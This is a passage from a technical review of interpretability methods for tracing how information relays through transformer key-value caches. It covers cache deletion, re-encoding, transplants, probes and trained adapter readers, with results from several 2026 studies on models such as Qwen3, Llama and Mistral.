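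Redundant copies cause the same problem even when the code is purely linear. If the state is $(x,x)$ and the probe reads only the first coordinate, removing that coordinate leaves the second. Retraining the probe would reveal the second copy, but not a copy at another token. In the small model, removing $x$ at $m$ leaves the content at $s$. As with redundant attention routes, researchers must remove the content from all suspected positions at the same time.

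Testing a pointer requires a probe that reads the reference instead of the answer. In the Llama-3-70B-Instruct story experiment, the last token held a reference to "first drink" before it held "coffee". Removing the direction for "coffee" at that stage would probably have no effect, even though the answer depends on the reference. Testing the pointer would require replacing the direction for "first drink" with the one for "second drink" and checking whether the model retrieves the story's other drink.

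## Removing the source or transplanting cached keys and values

Editing one direction at one token leaves the rest of the KV cache unchanged, so a later layer can attend to the source again and restore the content. To rule this out, researchers let the model process the source and the text that follows, delete the source's cached keys and values, and test what a probe or the model can still recover. Anything still recoverable must come from the cached entries of later tokens.

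### Early and late deletion

Late deletion removes the source after the intermediate tokens have attended to it, so they keep whatever they copied. Early deletion removes the source before the model processes those tokens, so they never receive its content. Researchers can also re-encode the remaining text by running the model afresh on a prompt without the source.

In the small model, the relay $m$ copies $x$ from the source $s$, and the probe's score at $t$ is $0.6x+0.4x$. The table also includes a cache transplant, which takes $m$'s keys and values from a run where the source had the opposite value.

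| Intervention | Head A | Head B | Score at $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.6x$ | $0.4x$ | $x$ |
| Delete $s$ after $m$ has copied it | 0 | $0.4x$ | $0.4x$ |
| Delete $s$ before the model processes $m$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Re-encode the text without $s$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transplant $m$ from a run with $-x$ | $0.6x$ | $-0.4x$ | $0.2x$ |

The relay's share is $0.4x$, the gap between late and early deletion. The transplant is consistent with this, since it moves the score from $x$ to $0.2x$, or 40% of the way to the donor's $-x$.

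For a single reading position, late deletion has the same effect as blocking attention from $t$ to $s$ in every layer. The two differ once the model generates more tokens, because deletion also prevents every new token from attending to the source.

Late deletion can overstate how much a relay normally contributes, because attention shifts to the remaining tokens, as it does under a mask. In the earlier example, where one head reads both $s$ and $m$, the score stays at $x$ after the deletion. Transplanting $m$'s value instead gives $0.2x$, because the source keeps its usual attention weight. Deletion therefore tests whether the relay is sufficient, while a transplant measures how much it supplies in an otherwise normal run.

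### Summaries that outlast their source

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, made late deletion a routine part of inference. They trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary of each one. Once a summary is written, the software deletes the block's keys and values but keeps the summary's, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block.

They compared late deletion with re-encoding to test whether these entries hold more than the summary's words. Qwen3-8B wrote its summary with the block in view in both conditions, but in re-encoding the software then discarded the cache and recomputed it from the prompt and the summaries alone. Accuracy on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was 66.1% with late deletion and 50.8% with re-encoding.

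The summary's entries evidently help the model in a way that the summary's text does not. But some of the loss may have occurred because the model was trained with late deletion, so its training had not included recomputed entries of this kind.

In a second experiment, Kontonis and colleagues tested for specific content by inserting a random five-digit passcode into one block of an existing chain of thought. They left the summaries unchanged and ran the model over the text with the usual deletions. They then trained probes on the keys and values of three summaries to predict each digit, where chance accuracy is 10%. None of the test passcodes appeared in training.

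| Summary under the probe | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the passcode's block, which could attend to it | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Next summary, written after the block's deletion | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| Previous summary, written before the passcode appeared | Chance | Chance |

The middle row shows the relay. The next summary could not attend to the passcode, so the digits must have reached it through the first summary's cache entries, perhaps also passing through the reasoning between the two summaries. This takes at least two attention steps, which may be why the fourth layer's keys and values gave only 10.8% and 12.8%, while the last layer's gave 26.5% and 22.4%.

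The model doesn't need the passcode to do the mathematics, but the passcode can still be read from the cached entries. In a small four-layer transformer, it was equally readable throughout training, even as the model got better at its task. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the architecture produces this channel without any training to use it. The probe therefore shows what the entries contain, and the accuracy loss shows that the model uses something in them, but the two experiments don't show which content it uses.

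### Answering after the code has left the window

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether models can use relayed content without special training. They kept only the latest 512 tokens in the cache, dropping the oldest entry each time a new one arrived. The text gave a secret code, continued with neutral filler and ended by asking for the code. They scored four candidate answers, so chance is 25%. As a control, they had the model re-encode only the last 512 tokens.

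When the code was one token past the edge of that final window, all five models still answered every question correctly, while accuracy on the re-encoded windows averaged 24.4%. This is not yet evidence of a relay, because the final token could still attend to the code directly. The cache drops its oldest entry only after processing the next token.

One token later, it no longer could, and accuracy was 32% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 47% for Qwen2.5-3B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. In at least the last three models, some intermediate token must have carried the code forward.

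That token may well have been part of the question. "Question: What is the secret code? Answer:" is roughly ten tokens long, and at this distance all but the last of them could still attend to the code. The model may have looked up the code once the question was clear and relayed it forward a few tokens, which would hardly count as a memory of the earlier text.

Longer distances make this explanation less likely. With a longer introduction to the code, and the code ten tokens outside the final window, Muse Glimmer still scored 96% and Mistral 89%, while Llama dropped to 56% and the two Qwen models were near chance. In another experiment, the text included advance notice that the secret would follow a certain marker. The code was 32 to 256 tokens outside the window, so it had left the cache before the question began. When fewer than 512 tokens of filler separated the notice from the code,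 Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. The filler or the start of the question must have held the code.

When the announcement had left the cache before the code arrived, the averages fell to 62.9% and 39.9%, and the other three models stayed close to chance. The two best models are the only two that use sliding-window attention, but they differ from the others in many other ways. DeLise and Cromelin point out that a wrong answer does not show that the content is gone, because the cache may still hold content that the model cannot use.

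### A log entry whose source is missing

In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) separated those two possibilities by applying probes and questions to the same cache entries. The models read a log in which one event sets a register ("register S is online") and a later one refers to it ("M mirrors S"). Cai and Cai dropped the cache entries for the first event, kept those for the second event and an unrelated decoy, and asked for the state of M, which the remaining text doesn't give.

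They ran every item twice, once with S online and once with S offline, and kept all the remaining words and positions identical. In Qwen3-8B, the answers differed in the direction of the missing event in 99 pairs and in the opposite direction in none. Because the remaining text is the same in both runs, re-encoding it would give the same answer, so the difference can come only from the retained cache entries.

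The ratio of 99 to 0 covers only pairs in which the answer changed. In a repetition with 256 pairs, the answer changed in 131, of which 130 followed the missing event and none went the other way. The relay is real, but it did not change the model's answer in about half the pairs.

Cai and Cai tried sixteen ways of referring to the source without naming its value, and the wording made a large difference. Qwen3-8B recovered the value in 94% of cases when a flag was described as "made consistent with" a check result, but in 52%, about chance, when it was described as "written from" the result.

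A linear probe found no such difference. In this test, two earlier events had opposite states, and the later event referred to one of them at random. A linear probe could not succeed using separate copies of the name and the states, just as it cannot tell from separate digits whether their sum is odd. Across all sixteen wordings and four models, the probe recovered the right state from the later event's cached values with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. Accuracy was at most 0.63 on the event just before it, which could attend to both states but not to the name. The models' answers were right between 39% and 98% of the time. The later event's cached values therefore combined name and state in every version, but the models could not always use the result to answer correctly.

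To test how far the plain value spreads, Cai and Cai probed the event that refers to the source and two further controls: an unrelated event in the same position, and the referring event encoded without the source. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Chance is 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125 in the first three rows and about 0.1 in the fourth.

| Content of the source | Model's own answer | Probe on referring event | Probe on unrelated event | Probe on event that never saw the source |
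|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two values | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| One of four values | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| One of eight values | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| First digit of a three-digit number | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Whether that number exceeds 500 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The unseen-source control confirms that the probe's success depends on the source. Accuracy in this control is slightly above chance in some rows because longer values shift the later event's position, which reveals something about the value. More surprisingly, the probe recovers the value from the unrelated event at least as well as from the event that refers to it, so a successful probe on a later token may show only that the token came after the source.

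References to references behaved like pointers. When a third event read "T mirrors M", Gemma-4-12B's answers about T followed the missing source in 41 pairs and opposed it in none, as long as the M event was still available. When only the T event was available, the answers followed the source in two pairs. The T event points the model to the M event, which supplies the content.

These logs are short and artificial. On questions about long real conversations, Cai and Cai detected no benefit from keeping the model's original encoding of later mentions rather than re-encoding those mentions alone. In a test of a tool-using agent, the right answer was still recoverable in 242 of 247 runs after the tool output where it first appeared was removed, but in 232 of the 247 the remaining text also contained the value. Researchers therefore need to search the remaining text for copies before attributing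 a surviving signal to the cache.

### Transplants into meaningless tokens

With filler tokens, no such copies can exist. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and inserted a row of dots before the answer. Dots, counting sequences or the alphabet raised accuracy on this task from 54% to about 72%, which suggests the model uses the extra positions for computation.

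They tested this on 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. They replaced the keys and values of 100 dots in one run with those from the other, the donor, and left the question's own keys and values in place. Among all possible next tokens, ranked by the model's scores, the donor's answer rose from a typical rank of 96 to 11. In 13% of cases it ranked first, and the model gave it as the answer.

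The dots could still play a large role despite the modest rate of full swaps, because the recipient's question was still in the cache. The answer position could read the original fact from there, and that fact conflicted with the information from the dots. The rank measures any shift towards the donor's answer, while the swap rate counts only the cases where the shift was large enough to change the answer to the donor's.

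A systems-of-equations task shows why researchers should count transfers of the donor's answer separately from other changes. Among 409 pairs, the transplant changed the recipient's answer in 34.7% but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4%. In 28.3% of pairs, the answer changed to something other than the donor's, which could result from any mismatch between the transplanted entries and the rest of the cache. But the donor's answer also rose from rank 236 to rank 15, which random damage would be unlikely to cause.

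The best evidence comes from additions of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements. Brauer and colleagues kept one number the same in donor and recipient and varied the other. Transplanting all 53 filler positions improved the donor answer's rank by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where a readout had detected the varied number improved it by 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 positions improved it by 12. The effect therefore depends on what the positions contain rather than on how many are transplanted.

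### A frozen writer and a trained reader

When a transplant fails or the model answers wrongly, the cache may lack the content or the model may be unable to use it. To distinguish these explanations, Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, kept the cache fixed and trained the model to read it.

Their prompts describe the contents of some boxes ("Box F has the needle"), state an operation ("Swap the contents of Box F and Box B") and ask what a box now contains. The operation line names no objects, but its keys and values could still contain information about them, because the model computed those entries after reading the descriptions.

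The writer is the unmodified model, which processes the prompt and fills the cache. The reader is the same model with a small set of extra trainable weights, called an adapter, that is active only at the question and answer tokens. Training therefore changes how the model reads the cache but never what the cache holds. Three masks determine what the reader can attend to:

| Mask | Parts of the problem that the reader can attend to | Purpose |
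|---|---|---|
| OPEN | Descriptions and operation | Normal reading |
| OP_ONLY | Operation line alone | Test what its entries hold |
| BLOCKED | Neither | Score without any information |

Wu and Shomali trained one set of readers under OP_ONLY and, as a control, others on the same data with everything visible. They then tested all readers under OP_ONLY on 32 sets of boxes and objects. The ranges cover two questions and, for the trained readers, three training runs.

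| Model | Untrained reader | Trained with everything visible | Trained on the operation line alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.75–0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03–0.25 | 0.88–0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00–0.25 | 0.78–1.00 |

The cache contained the information, but the models could hardly use it. The control readers show that training on the task was not enough to change this. During training, they could get the answers from the descriptions, so they did not have to learn another way.

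The untrained model does use the operation line, mainly as a pointer. Wu and Shomali showed this with short programs in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose the recipient program contains $a=14$, $b=18$, $c=20$, $d=11$ and the operation $a=b+1$, which makes $a$ 19. They transplanted the cached entries for the operation line from a program with the same four values but the operation $a=c+1$. The untrained model then answered 21, the value of $c+1$, in 64.2% of cases, up from 0.8% without the transplant. The share fell to zero when they hid the line that states $c=20$, so the model had used the transplanted entries to locate $c$ and had read its value from the visible text.

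To test the payload, they hid all four values and transplanted the cached entries for the line $a=b+1$ from a program in which $b$ was 22. The donor program's correct answer, 23, could come only from the transplanted entries. The trained readers answered 23 in 46.7% to 50.8% of cases, and the untrained model did so in 11.7%. Both the pointer and the payload came from the keys and values of the single token that names $b$ in the operation, mostly in layers 12 to 15 of 32.

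Normally, the model relies almost completely on re-reading. Hiding only the line that states $b$ lowered its accuracy from 93.3% to zero, even though the operation line still held the value. This fits Tang and colleagues' conclusion that models gather the contents of a box when asked for them. It also explains how a model could keep some kind of running record without using it to answer.

The gap between what the cache holds and what the model uses does not always appear. Wu and Shomali also gave the untrained Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam collection and hid the question when the model came to answer. The answer choices, whose tokens had already attended to the question, remained visible. The model scored 59.9%, compared with 63.8% when it could see everything and 34.6% when it was given only the choices from the start. Late deletion therefore scored far above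 re-encoding, so here the untrained model used the question content relayed through the choice tokens very well.

### Does the trained reader retrieve or compute?

Because the writer is frozen, the cache must already have contained the information a trained reader uses, but not necessarily in the form the reader outputs. An adapter might learn to copy out a stored value, or it might learn to compute the value from related information in the cache, as a flexible probe can.

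In the program task, the reader retrieves some values and computes others when answering. With only the token for $b$ transplanted, it gave the donor's value of $b$ in 46.7% to 55.8% of cases when asked for $b$, which looks like retrieval. When asked for $a$, it gave the donor's value of $b$ plus one, although transplanting all the other tokens of the operation had no effect. The cache evidently supplied $b$, and the reader added one when answering. A successful answer about $a$ therefore does not show that the model stored the result of the operation.

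The reader's errors on new numbers are also evidence against simple copying. In the code version of the swap task, readers trained on values from 10 to 25 scored 3.0% to 16.8% on values from 30 to 45. The size of the other numbers in the program had little effect, but accuracy fell sharply whenever the answer was outside the training range. Training on values from 10 to 99 raised accuracy on values from 30 to 45 to between 36.0% and 47.0%, but accuracy on values from 200 to 299 stayed below 3%. A general copying mechanism should work for any number the model can write, so these readers seem instead to have learned how the cache represents particular values.

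Wu and Shomali tried to separate the two explanations by training only parts of the adapter. If the reader only has to attend to the right place, changing its queries and keys should be enough. That change was enough, but so was changing only the weights that process what attention retrieves. They leave the question open, and note that they neither varied the adapter's size nor trained a control adapter of the same capacity. It would help to run a version of Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which researchers train the same adapter to output arbitrary labels for each combination of values and measure how well it does.

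A low score from a trained reader also doesn't reliably show that a value is absent. A reader trained on the operation line scored only 5.5% when restricted to a later filler line, but it had not been trained on filler, so the value may still have been there.

A stronger negative result comes from readers that Wu and Shomali did train to report variables that the operation $a=b+1$ does not mention. These readers learned almost nothing from the operation line. This seems to conflict with the finding that unrelated log events held the source's value perfectly. One possible reason is that the program's operation line follows four values, which may be harder to tell apart than one. The models and readouts also differ, so a direct comparison would need both methods on the same cache.

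### Mismatched positions

Many models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that grows with the position. If $R_j$ is the rotation for position $j$, the match score before scaling is

$$(R_t q)\cdot(R_j k)=q\cdot R_{j-t}\,k ,$$

so it depends on the distance between the two tokens. When the donor's source is two tokens longer than the recipient's, every later key from the donor has the rotation for a position two places further on. A transplant then changes the apparent distance along with the content. Wu and Shomali avoided this by using values with equal numbers of tokens, and their code refused to run unless the positions matched.

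The error can be large. Cai and Cai changed a fact in long conversations and measured how much the cache entries of later, unchanged turns differed as a result. The difference averaged 0.140 of an entry's size, but only 0.066 for turns that kept exactly the same position.

Deletion raises the same problem, because researchers have to decide whether to close the gap it leaves. Cai and Cai compared leaving the retained entries in their original positions with packing them together in Gemma-4-12B, where 40 of the 48 layers attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. When the relevant event was about 200 tokens before the question, the answers followed its content in 22 of 32 pairs with either method. When it was about 1,590 tokens before, they followed it in 14 pairs with the original positions and 6 with packing.

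An extra event can weaken a relay even when it has no relevant content. Keeping one in the log lowered the missing source's effect on Qwen3-8B's answers from 33.6 to 13.8 percentage points. The extra event also moved the question further from the event that held the value, so the drop could be due to the event's presence, the added distance, or both.

### Donors that differ in more than the content

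A cached span contains traces of everything before it, so a transplant can carry over a topic, a writing style or a different problem along with the content of interest. The cleanest donors differ from the recipient in only one fact, and the transplanted text is identical in both. To test whether a lasting emotional state is stored in the cache, as Sofroniew and colleagues suggested, a researcher would need two conversations that differ only in an early passage, and would transplant the cache for the later turns alone.

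Transplanting a span back into its own run should change nothing, which checks the software. A donor with entirely different values should not produce the predicted answer, and in the program task such donors produced it in at most 5% of cases. A third control uses a donor that differs from the recipient only in an irrelevant detail. Wu and Shomali trained readers on stories in which somebody moves an object, and asked where the object had been at the start. Transplanting the sentence about the move from a story with a different starting place switched nearly all answers, while donors that differed only in room names left them unchanged.

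When there are only two possible answers, the surrounding text can also reveal the correct one. If a decoy event always has the opposite value to the missing event, a model can answer correctly by choosing the value the decoy doesn't have. Cai and Cai therefore chose the decoy's value independently of the missing value. They estimate that about four fifths of the successes on two-valued content came from recalling the missing value.

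### Rounding errors in a rebuilt cache

Rounding errors can affect comparisons between a retained cache and a re-encoded one. A model builds its cache token by token as it writes, while re-encoding processes the whole text in a single pass. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but they perform operations in a different order, so rounding after each operation can make their results differ.

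Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, measured the consequences in a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen2.5. For each of 200 science questions, the model continued the same partly written solution twice, once with a cache built each way. In BF16, a number format that keeps two or three significant digits, 166 of the 200 continuations and 49 of the final answers differed. In FP32, which keeps about seven digits, no continuations differed.

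Repeating each construction exactly always gave the same text, so random variation did not cause the differences. Lorup also swapped the whole cache between the two versions. The continuation followed the cache in both directions in all 24 divergent cases selected from the first model and all 43 found in a later version of it. A whole-cache transplant can therefore look like a perfect transfer of content even when the donor and recipient were given the same words.

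The safest control is to build both caches in the same way. For the MEMENTO comparison, this would mean recomputing the summary's entries in one pass with the block still visible, and then again without it. Rounding is unlikely to explain that 15-point loss, since Lorup found 93 correct answers when the cache was built one way and 95 when it was built the other. Rounding matters more for studies that count changes in individual outputs. In Lorup's experiment the first token never differed, and the texts typically diverged only after 88 tokens, so rounding is also less likely to affect a next-token score than a long answer. Donor pairs also help, because rounding should not favour the missing value and could hardly produce 99 changes in one direction and none in the other.
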